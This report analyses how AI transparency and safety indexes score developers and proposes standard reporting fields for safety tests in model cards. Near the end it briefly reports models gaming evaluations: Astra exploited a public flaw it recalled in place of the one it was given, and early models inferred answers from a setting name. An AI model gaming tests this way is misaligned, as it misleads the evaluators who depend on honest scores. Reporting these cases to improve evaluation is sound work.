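| Average, 60% of the weight on safety tests | 56 | 52 |
| Average, 40% of the weight on safety tests | 44 | 58 |
| Geometric mean, 60% of the weight on safety tests | 46 | 50 |

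Company A leads whenever safety tests carry more than 5/9 of the weight, or about 56%. Researchers can't determine from the companies' documents whether the weight should be above or below that threshold. The last row keeps the 60% weight but multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so A gets 80^0.6 × 20^0.4. This puts B ahead again because multiplying penalises uneven records, whereas an ordinary average lets a company make up for silence on one topic with detail on another.

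Counting every item equally is also a choice of weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 yes/no indicators of what they disclose, with one point for each indicator they met. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its training data and five concern risks, so data acquisition counts 2.4 times as much as risk. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39. If the four smallest topics are dropped and the other 15 count equally, Amazon leads by 42 to 40.

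### Why xAI scored both 14 and 80

In December 2025, two scoring projects put xAI at opposite ends of the industry. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tying it with the image-model company Midjourney for last place among 13 companies. The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, placed xAI in its top group at about 80%, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic.

*Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, examines the same kind of disagreement in ratings of corporate sustainability. It compares six rating agencies whose scores for the same companies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71. After sorting the agencies' indicators into common categories, the paper attributes 56% of the disagreement to measurement (agencies score the same category differently), 38% to scope (agencies cover different categories) and 6% to the weight agencies give each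 category.

For the categories that two raters share, let *w* be a category's weight and *s* the company's score in it. The gap between raters 1 and 2 is then

Σ w₁(s₁ − s₂) + Σ (w₁ − w₂)s₂ + scope.

The first sum is the measurement term, and the second is the weight term. The scope term is the points the company earned in categories that only rater 1 covers, minus the points it earned in categories that only rater 2 covers.

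The published figures are enough for a rough version of this calculation for xAI, with the Atlas as rater 1. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points. Four were for topics that the Atlas also covers (three for its acceptable use policy and one for computing resources), and the other ten were for topics that the Atlas mostly leaves out, such as release practices. xAI got no points for training data, risks or the safeguards trained into the model. Under the Atlas's weights, the same findings on the shared topics would be worth about 6.6 points.

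| Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Measurement | +67 to +73 |
| Weight | +3 |
| Scope | −10 to −4 |
| Total | +66 |

The ranges reflect the fact that one Atlas topic, the model's inputs and outputs, is worth up to six points and has no counterpart in the other index. Matching the remaining topics takes some judgement, but measurement would still account for more than 50 points even if xAI had earned full marks for everything the Atlas calls "model details".

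The measurements also differ in the models and dates they cover. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published that November, but their paper does not list the 50 models behind its company averages. The scoring standards differ too. Wan and colleagues accepted only official company sources and gave a point only if a disclosure met the indicator's criteria. The Atlas gives partial credit and relies on unverified labels from language models.

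The newer card probably explains some of the gap. Safety evaluations and critical risks account for 45 of the Atlas's 100 points, so a company needs at least 25 of those 45 to reach 80%. Wan and colleagues gave Grok 3 none of their five points for risks. A much better card could have produced that change, but xAI began publishing extensive documentation only nine months later, with Grok 4.6. Scoring the same card under both sets of rules would show how much of the gap comes from the rules.

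Mamirov and colleagues chose heavy safety weights so that gaps in safety reporting would stand out. They acknowledge that companies could raise their scores by concentrating on the heavily weighted sections. They respond that their software checks for substance as well as headings, and that comparisons with other companies and earlier models would expose selective disclosure. Both safeguards depend on accurate labels.

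### From 37 to 58 to 40

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions. In October 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies, whose average score was 37. In May 2024, it used the same 100 indicators for 14 companies but asked them to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. In December 2025, the average for 13 companies was 40.69.

Much of the first rise came from researchers asking companies for reports. In 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them. The rise in transparency was real because the public gained this information, but it is better evidence of what companies will disclose when researchers ask than of what they disclose unprompted.

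The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index has 55 new indicators, 36 adapted ones and only nine unchanged ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that disclosures would be useful. For instance, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Stanford HAI still described the results as a decline in transparency, first in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the edition, and again in its 2026 AI Index.

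The set of companies also changed, as five left the index and four joined. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, so the team gathered the information for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI).

#### The same companies in both years

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all these changes may have contributed to the fall. To remove the effect of changes in which companies were scored, they looked at the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. They describe AI21 Labs' fall as slight, and the ranges below assume that it lost at least 1 point but fewer than OpenAI's 14.

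| Companies compared | Change in average score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Everyone scored in each year (14, then 13) | −17 |
| The six that appear in all three editions | −10 to −12 |
| The nine scored in both years | −5 to −7 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | −1 to −2 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. A footnote in the paper lists score changes for six companies, all of which fell, by an average of 15.5 points. The list leaves out IBM and Writer, so it would seem to confirm the headline fall only to someone who took those six for the whole group.

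The last row of the table depends heavily on IBM. The scores of the other six companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by an average of 6 to 8 points. An average also describes these companies poorly, because their changes ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 31.

Who writes the report matters because companies can disclose information that outsiders could not have found. In 2025, company-written reports averaged 54 points and team-written ones 25. Some of that gap reflects real differences in openness, since the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators that the team could check for itself, such as whether a company had released its model's weights. They averaged 4.6 points on these indicators and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap in relative terms. Companies could also respond to their draft scores, and the average rose by 9.7 points between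 the drafts and the final version.

#### What the unchanged indicators show

The nine unchanged indicators are the fairest to compare, but the paper gives only examples from them, not totals. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Both companies disclosed less, whereas Mistral lost the point for open weights because it switched to a closed flagship model.

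Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate declines in disclosure, so the examples can't establish an average. Other disclosures became more common. For example, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model's weights from theft, some for the first time in response to the index's request.

Participation is better evidence of a decline because it doesn't depend on the indicators. The team asked 19 companies to take part in 2024, and 14 submitted reports. In 2025 it asked 23, and seven submitted reports. Comparisons between companies are also more reliable than the change in the average, because the new indicators applied to every company. Meta scored four points less than IBM in 2024 and 64 points less in 2025. A stricter list that lowered both scores equally could not have widened the gap, though the new indicators may have suited IBM better.

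Whether the scores have risen or fallen depends on the starting year. The six companies in every edition of the index averaged 36 in 2023, about 53 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so their average fell in the last year but was still seven points higher than when the index began. Among these six, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

### Linking an old list to a new one

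Statistical offices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. One remedy is overlap scoring, in which researchers score the same year's documents with both the old and new indicators. Suppose the 2025 average was 41 on the new indicators but would have been 52 on the old ones. Of the 17-point drop from 58, six points would then be the companies' own decline, and the other 11 would come from the stricter list.

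Chain-linking uses the overlap to continue the old series. If the average on the new list rises from 41 to 45 the next year, adding the four-point gain takes the linked series from 52 to 56, while applying the proportional gain (52 × 45/41) takes it to 57. Researchers should choose one method in advance, because the gap between their results grows with each link.

The same approach works when the set of scored companies changes from year to year. Researchers calculate the change between consecutive years using only companies scored in both, then join these changes into a series. Linking capability tests through shared models relies on the same kind of overlap.

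The Stanford team could still score the 2025 reports on the old indicators, since the reports are public. Scoring the nine repeat companies on the 91 old indicators that the team changed or dropped would take 819 more decisions, compared with 1,300 for the edition itself. The result would be biased, however, because companies write reports to answer the questions they are asked. A report written for the new list may omit something the old list rewarded, which would exaggerate the decline. Scoring the 2024 reports on the new list would have the opposite bias. The true change probably lies between the two results.

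After several links, the first and latest lists may have no indicators in common. The series can still show whether companies disclosed more or less from one year to the next, but not whether they disclose more on any particular topic than they did in the first year.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' safety practices as well as their disclosure. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven experts, who graded the companies in the domains they knew. An A counts as 4 points and an F as 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

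| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The institute's scores are more comparable across editions than Stanford's because it kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition and most of its panel. Letter grades still make small changes look large. The table seems to round scores down, so OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ and becomes a C, although the institute calls it a C+ elsewhere in the same document. If the winter edition used the same rule, OpenAI may have lost as little as 0.02 points, while xAI lost at least 0.35 and DeepSeek at least 0.53, which rounding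 can't explain.

xAI's fall also coincided with its first failure to answer the institute's survey. The five companies that did answer are the top five in the table. They may simply have better practices, but answering also gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true.

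The weights are partly hidden because experts could emphasise whichever indicators they thought most important within a domain. The institute admits that this freedom is in tension with consistency. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often they agreed. The six domains count equally, even though each contains between four and ten indicators. If an expert weighted indicators equally within each domain, an indicator in the smallest domain would count 2.5 times as much as one in the largest.

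The journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was also the one facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target a school in Iran. The index's experts had also criticised Anthropic's military work. But military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, or 1/54 of the score if the weights are equal. A company whose mark on it fell from best to worst would lose only 0.08 points.

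Grading each company by its weakest domain would prevent this offsetting. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail. That ranking would show the most serious weaknesses but would no longer separate Meta from Mistral.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), and Apple scored lowest (13.3%).

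A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights, but some of them may have strong security that they prefer not to describe. Wang and colleagues reply that a public promise should come with public evidence, and that each indicator on this topic was met by at least one company.

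The commitment on watermarking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, at 92.2%. Many companies got full marks for it because they make no audio or image models. A company that makes only text models could earn four points this way, as many as Apple earned on the whole list. Coding these four indicators as "not applicable" would lower such a company's percentage. For example, a score of 13 out of 30 (43%) would become 9 out of 26 (35%).

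The commitments were often vaguely worded, and the two people who scored each item initially agreed on only 75.6% of items, compared with 89.4% for the 2025 transparency index. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues concede that yes/no items can oversimplify, but they published every score with its justification so that others can combine the scores differently.

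OpenAI scored 30 percentage points higher than IBM in this study but 60 points lower (35 to 95) in the 2025 transparency index. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Much of the reversal comes from a difference in scope. The index has 34 points for how a company builds its model, including its data and computing power, and the White House commitments hardly cover these topics. IBM earned all 34 points, and OpenAI earned at most three. The index also used newer evidence, and IBM had written a detailed report for it.

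### Whether disclosure tracks safety

The transparency index does not directly measure how safe a model is. IBM earned its point for evaluating risks by publishing results between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, where higher is better, and it would have earned the same point with results of 0.2. Companies also earn points for disclosing facts with little bearing on safety, such as the cost of building the model. Wan and colleagues defend transparency as a means to several social goals, including competition and better policy, and do not claim that their scores rank models by safety.

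Disclosure could still be a useful clue if careful companies tend to be open ones. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 safety index, and their rankings on the two have a correlation of about 0.79. This is partly circular because the safety index also rewards disclosure. The safety index's "Current Harms" domain is a better comparison because it includes the results of outside safety benchmarks, and its correlation with the transparency index is about 0.91.

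That is more agreement than chance would usually produce with eight companies, but it is not clear evidence that companies that disclose more build safer models. The experts graded "Current Harms" partly on incidents, privacy and military work, and they had seen what each company disclosed. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a rating agency's overall opinion of a company tended to influence its scores in individual categories, and the same could have happened here. Larger safety teams might also produce both longer reports and better benchmark results. The three companies that disclosed most, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, aren't in the safety index.

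Evidence from tests of AI agents seems to point the other way. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave when they act autonomously. Developers of open-weight models had averaged 50 in the 2025 transparency index, compared with 35 for developers of closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, so without those two companies the open group disclosed less than the closed group and behaved worse in the later tests. The tests also involved different models from a later year. A fairer check would compare how fully a developer documented a model with how that same version performed in outside tests.

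## Which reporting fields would be enough

Outsiders could compare model cards much more easily if developers reported roughly twenty facts about each safety test in a fixed form. Most of these facts are numbers and settings that testing software can record automatically, such as how many attempts the model had. California already requires the largest developers to publish summaries of some safety assessments, but its law does not list the details needed for comparison.

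### The removal test

A field is minimal if researchers can't compute a stated comparison without it. To test this, they can delete the field and look for two cases that match in every remaining field but need different answers. Suppose two developers each report that 6% of attacks on their models succeeded. If the first developer made 50 attacks, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 16%. If the second made 5,000, the true rate is probably between 5.4% and 6.7%. The two reports look identical if they omit the number of attacks, so this field is minimal for any comparison that needs a margin of error.

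Researchers have to delete fields one at a time, checking after each deletion whether the remaining fields are still unnecessary. For example, a card might give the number of successes, the number of attempts and the percentage. Any two of these give the third, so each seems unnecessary by itself, but deleting all three would remove the result.

The table applies the test to 19 fields. The list is new and draws on earlier proposals and on comparisons that have gone wrong. No standards body has adopted it.

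| Field | Comparison that becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and release dates | A model before and after an update that kept its name |
| Card version and date | What the developer disclosed at launch and what it added later |
| Test name and version | Scores from before and after a change to the questions |
| Number of items and how the developer chose them | A full test and a selected part of it |
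| Answer format and scoring rule | Scores for picking one right answer and for finding all of them |
| Overlap between the test and the training data | A model that practised on similar items and one that did not |
| Safeguards on or off | A model by itself and a finished product |
| Tools and surrounding software | A model that can run code and one that can't |
| Attempts per item | Success at the first try and success within four |
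| Token limit or effort level | A model at medium effort and another at maximum effort |
| Successes and trials | A real gap between two scores and a chance one |
| Runs per item and margin of error | Many different questions and a few questions repeated |
| Refusals and how the developer scored them | What a model knows and what it will tell a user |
| Previous model's result under the same conditions | One model and its successor |
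| Human baseline in the same format | A model and an expert |
| Who ran the test, with what access, and who could edit the account | A developer's own result and an independent one |
| Threshold and when the developer set it | A result and a limit fixed in advance |
| Decision and reasons | Two companies' verdicts on similar results |
| Status of each expected test (run, not run or withheld) and the reason | The share of companies that ran a test and the share that published it |

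A test is "expected" if the developer's safety framework names it, the developer's previous card reported it, or the industry has agreed that everyone should run it. The first two conditions don't require companies to agree with each other. Some readers care about a model's size, training hardware and energy use, but these aren't on the list because nobody needs them to compare two safety results.

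Counting refusals as correct answers can change how many test limits a model is reported to have passed. OpenAI ran four biology tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached its "High" threshold. Astra's raw scores passed OpenAI's indicative limits on two of them. On a third test, about practical laboratory knowledge, its raw score was 63.33%, below the limit of 80%, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI therefore reported that Astra had passed three of the four limits, while a dataset with only the raw scores would show two.

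Other entries matter because companies and testers don't always describe a test run consistently. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, but calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early" in another report. METR also states that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication because it had given the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark.

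### Fewer fields for simpler questions

Researchers can answer many questions without all 19 fields. To see which developers test for which dangers, they need only the model version, the name of each test and its status.

To measure whether a developer's new model resists attacks better than its predecessor, researchers need the number of successful attacks and trials for each model, the number of runs, the scoring rule, and an assurance that both models were tested under the same conditions. They don't need to know what the other conditions were, because these didn't change between the two models. A developer could keep its attack prompts secret and still let outsiders calculate the change in resistance.

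Comparing two developers requires nearly the whole list, because differences in their test conditions don't cancel out. If companies will accept only a few new fields at first, the best ones to ask for are probably the previous model's result, which lets researchers follow changes at each company, and the status of each expected test, which shows how many results are missing.

### One result from GPT-6 Astra

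The next table fills in the fields for Astra's score on a virology test, using OpenAI's written account in the card.

| Field | What OpenAI reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and dates | GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026 | An identifier for the exact version tested |
| Card version | A dated change log | Nothing |
| Test name and version | Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology, with questions from SecureBio | A version number |
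| Items | 322 questions | Nothing |
| Answer format and scoring | Four to ten statements per question, with credit only for the complete correct set | Nothing |
| Overlap with training | | Everything |
| Safeguards | The model had its usual training to refuse | Whether outer filters were on |
| Tools and software | | Everything |
| Attempts per item | | Everything |
| Token limit or effort | | Everything |
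| Successes and trials | 55.78% | The counts |
| Runs and margin of error | | Everything |
| Refusals | 63.11% if refusals count as correct | Nothing |
| Previous model | | Everything |
| Human baseline | 36 virologists, with an average of 22.1% | How many questions each expert answered |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, with a separate run by SecureBio | Nothing |
| Threshold | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of the experts | When OpenAI set it |
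| Decision | Treated as High, as a precaution | Nothing |
| Expected tests | Eight current biology tests and two that OpenAI is retiring, with reasons | Nothing |

OpenAI's text fills seven fields completely and six partly, and leaves six empty. OpenAI also published a chart of the result with a note about estimated costs, so a coder should check the chart for effort levels and earlier models before marking those fields as missing.

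Arithmetic can narrow some of the gaps. Astra gets either full credit or none for each question, but 55.78% of 322 questions is 179.6, so the score is probably an average over several runs. The smallest number of runs that fits both published scores is five, since 898 correct answers out of 1,610 is 55.78% and 1,016 is 63.11%.

The number of runs affects the margin of error. The margin would be about 5.4 percentage points if Astra got the same questions right in all five runs, and about 2.4 points if its five answers to one question were no more alike than its answers to different questions. OpenAI could have saved readers from having to work this out by printing the counts and the number of runs.

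The refusal field is complete, and it makes another comparison possible. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on its Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out refused questions, and got 57.8%. OpenAI's 55.78% looks two points lower. But OpenAI's two scores imply that refusals cost Astra 7.33 points, so its score without refused questions would be

55.78 / (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%,

which is 2.4 points higher than SecureBio's. Neither gap is large enough to establish a real difference, especially since the two versions of the model may have differed, but the choice of refusal rule alone reverses the order.

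### What other proposals would add

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, calls for developers to report 20 to 30 core fields for every high-impact model. That is about as long as the list above, but the fields differ. Its examples are intended uses, the main benchmarks with their exact names, broad types of training data and known areas of risk. Of these, only the exact benchmark names would help someone compare two scores.

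The Atlas adds more by proposing that developers publish the fields as JSON, a text format that software can read because it pairs each field's name with a value. A JSON file can distinguish a score of zero from an empty field and from a result that the developer withheld. Developers could keep their long PDFs and attach the file. Mamirov and colleagues considered writing a new documentation standard instead, but feared that few companies would adopt another one. They also considered voluntary writing advice, which would leave the fields undefined, and a single worldwide regulation, which they expected to be slow and possibly weak.

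Audit Cards, which McCaslin and colleagues describe in their review of reporting standards, record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing power, their access to data and whether anyone reviewed their work. These details would add to the field on who ran the test. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute examined how well people could oversee Astra by reading its reasoning. According to OpenAI's card, the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. A reader who saw only "tested by the AI Security Institute" would assume the testing was more thorough.

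The US standards agency NIST has published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide would mainly improve how testers produce the numbers they report. But it is advice, and a company could follow most of it without publishing a table that outsiders can combine with another company's.

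Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, published draft disclosure recommendations in 2026 for companies' financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope, a consultant to the group, and Wallace, who works for it, explain the thinking behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026). They want companies to use standard topics and consistent methods, publish on a regular schedule, and state who in management and on the board is responsible for risk. These recommendations add information about the company to the minimal fields, which describe individual tests.

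Allison-Hope and Wallace also borrow materiality from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably influence a reader's decision. This is stricter than the removal test, because a comparison can be computable without mattering to anyone. They point out that benchmark scores may be useful to researchers and customers but mean little to investors or policymakers. Any list of fields should therefore name its intended readers. The list above is for researchers, who can simplify it for others.

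While developing Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed practitioners about which items they could not work without and which were merely helpful. They also decided that an incomplete record should still count, because rejecting partial entries gives developers a reason to submit nothing.

### What the law requires

California's law SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes a finding that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". But the law doesn't prescribe a standard form for test results. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release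 date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Of these seven items, only the release date is among the minimal fields.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outsiders took part, and other steps they took under their safety framework. A model card can contain all this. The law sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a developer could probably comply without giving the number of attempts or the previous model's score. Each developer also explains in its own framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so two companies could update their models to the same extent and publish different numbers of reports.

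SB 53 would make standard fields more powerful because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be easier to show that a developer had entered the wrong number of attempts than that it had misled people by calling a test "extensive".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says amendments brought it closer to California's law. The act requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill, she wrote in a memo that the changes would require published frameworks with "standardized criteria", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It may also be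 easier to add detail later in New York, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to carry out the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If those powers extend to the form of the report, the office could specify fields without new legislation.

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 with annual audits from 2030, but the final law only requires large developers to report how far outsiders were involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped audits too. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes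 it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a model report covering their risk assessment, their safeguards and their reasons for considering the release acceptable. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the OECD's voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD posts the answers online. The questions concern the organisation as a whole, so the answers are a poor source of results for particular models.

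| | What the public gets | What only authorities get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report with each new model | Large developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report with each new model | Reports of serious incidents | January 2027 |
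| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports | August 2025 |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | Nothing | February 2025 |

Internal use is the largest area that California keeps confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public requirements. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain the summaries through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals for serious incidents, but the law doesn't require totals for the assessments. A dataset built from model cards will therefore miss dangers that arise before release unless companies volunteer the information.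 Some companies do, including Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on the scope of its redactions.

### What standard reporting did for medicine

Medical researchers have used two kinds of reporting standards long enough to measure their effects. A core outcome set is an agreed list of what every trial of a treatment for a given disease should measure. The CONSORT checklist, first published in 1996, lists what authors should report about how they ran a randomised trial, whatever it measured. The minimal fields resemble CONSORT, whereas a core outcome set for AI would be a short list of dangers that every developer has to test for.

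Core outcome sets can make results much easier to combine, but only if researchers use them. Rheumatoid arthritis researchers agreed on a set in the early 1990s that included pain, swollen joints and physical function. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson (2017), in *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets using ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 116 of 143 registered trials with available results (81%) reported the full set. Drug regulators in the US and Europe had recommended similar outcomes, which probably increased uptake.

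Core outcome sets for other diseases have been less successful. The COMET Initiative, which began in 2010, promotes these sets and keeps a database of them. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely across different areas of health*, found that the share of trials using a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. An agreed list of AI safety tests could be as little used as the gout set if no regulator or large customer asked for it.

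The CONSORT checklist seems to have improved reporting modestly. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues examined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. They compared journals that endorsed the checklist with journals that didn't on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. For example, their articles were about 1.8 times as likely to explain how researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would receive. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also be more careful in other ways, so the checklist might not explain the whole difference.

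Endorsement also did not stop selective reporting. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes specified in advance and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre's team could detect this only because the trial researchers had registered their plans or written protocols before seeing the results.

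Model cards need the same kind of advance list. If a developer decides which tests were "expected" after seeing the scores, it can leave out a test with an embarrassing score and still complete every field. A public list dated before testing began would prevent this. The developer could withhold the questions and attack methods, since outsiders need only the test names to check whether each test appears in the card.

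### Objections to a standard form

Some details of dangerous-capability tests could help people misuse a model, mostly sample questions, attack prompts and descriptions of how testers got the best performance from the model. The number of questions or attempts would rarely help an attacker. Developers could show the risky details only to an independent body that vouches for them in the card, as they can under STREAM.

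The exemption is easy to abuse, because a developer could cite security to hide a bad score. The outside body should therefore state what it examined and whether the published summary is accurate. California's redaction rule is a useful model for the reason field. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the original for five years. It may redact to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. A dataset should record which justification the developer gave, because a trade-secret redaction doesn't indicate that the test found anything dangerous.

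The effort of reporting is a more serious objection to some fields than to others. A card with 60 test results would have 1,140 cells, but software can copy many of them from test logs. Every Eval Ever already has converters for three widely used testing programs. Reuel and colleagues warn that asking people to fill in new forms by hand duplicates work, and that such forms have rarely caught on.

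Testing the previous model again takes more computing power, but OpenAI already does this for many of its tests. Human baselines are harder to automate. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for one of Astra's biology tests and 12 for another. A developer can reuse a baseline for later models as long as the test stays the same. A smaller company could enter "not run" and give cost as the reason.

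Companies may also train their models to do well on whatever they have to report. Standard fields create less pressure to do this than standard tests, because a developer can describe any test in the same form. But a core set of tests would be vulnerable, and public tests can lose their value even without one. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and used that. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated for this reason.

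The field on training overlap would reveal part of the problem, and tests with new or private questions would reduce it. For each of Astra's fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model it had not used to produce training data. If OpenAI reported results for the two halves separately, readers could see whether Astra resists attacks in general or mainly the kind it was trained on.

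A standard could also lock in tests that researchers don't yet understand well. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models look for the one protein among five that binds to a target. Some early versions of its models inferred that each question had exactly one right answer from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting in the test software. A law that required this test by name would have kept a faulty measure in use. Laws should therefore specify the reporting fields and leave the list of tests to a body that can revise it, with old and new tests overlapping for a time.

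Even that overlap would not always produce a continuous series. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both tests that OpenAI is retiring, but higher on a new test of predicting protein function, 0.40 to 0.30. When old and new tests rank the models differently, starting a new series is better than linking the old results to the new ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies might complete the form without testing any better. As with STREAM, a thorough description of a bad test would satisfy every field. Evidence from biology also suggests that forms alone may achieve little. In the IICARus trial, published in 2019, researchers randomly selected some of 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* and asked their authors to complete ARRIVE, a reporting checklist for animal studies. No manuscript in either group fully complied with the checklist.

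Completed fields would at least make weak tests easier to spot. A developer that gave its model one attempt, no tools and a low token limit would have to report this next to a reassuring score. But readers couldn't tell from the fields alone whether the entries were true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many relevant details are confidential and companies shouldn't check their own work. They propose that independent auditors get access to internal records, publish redacted reports, and share the full versions with company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

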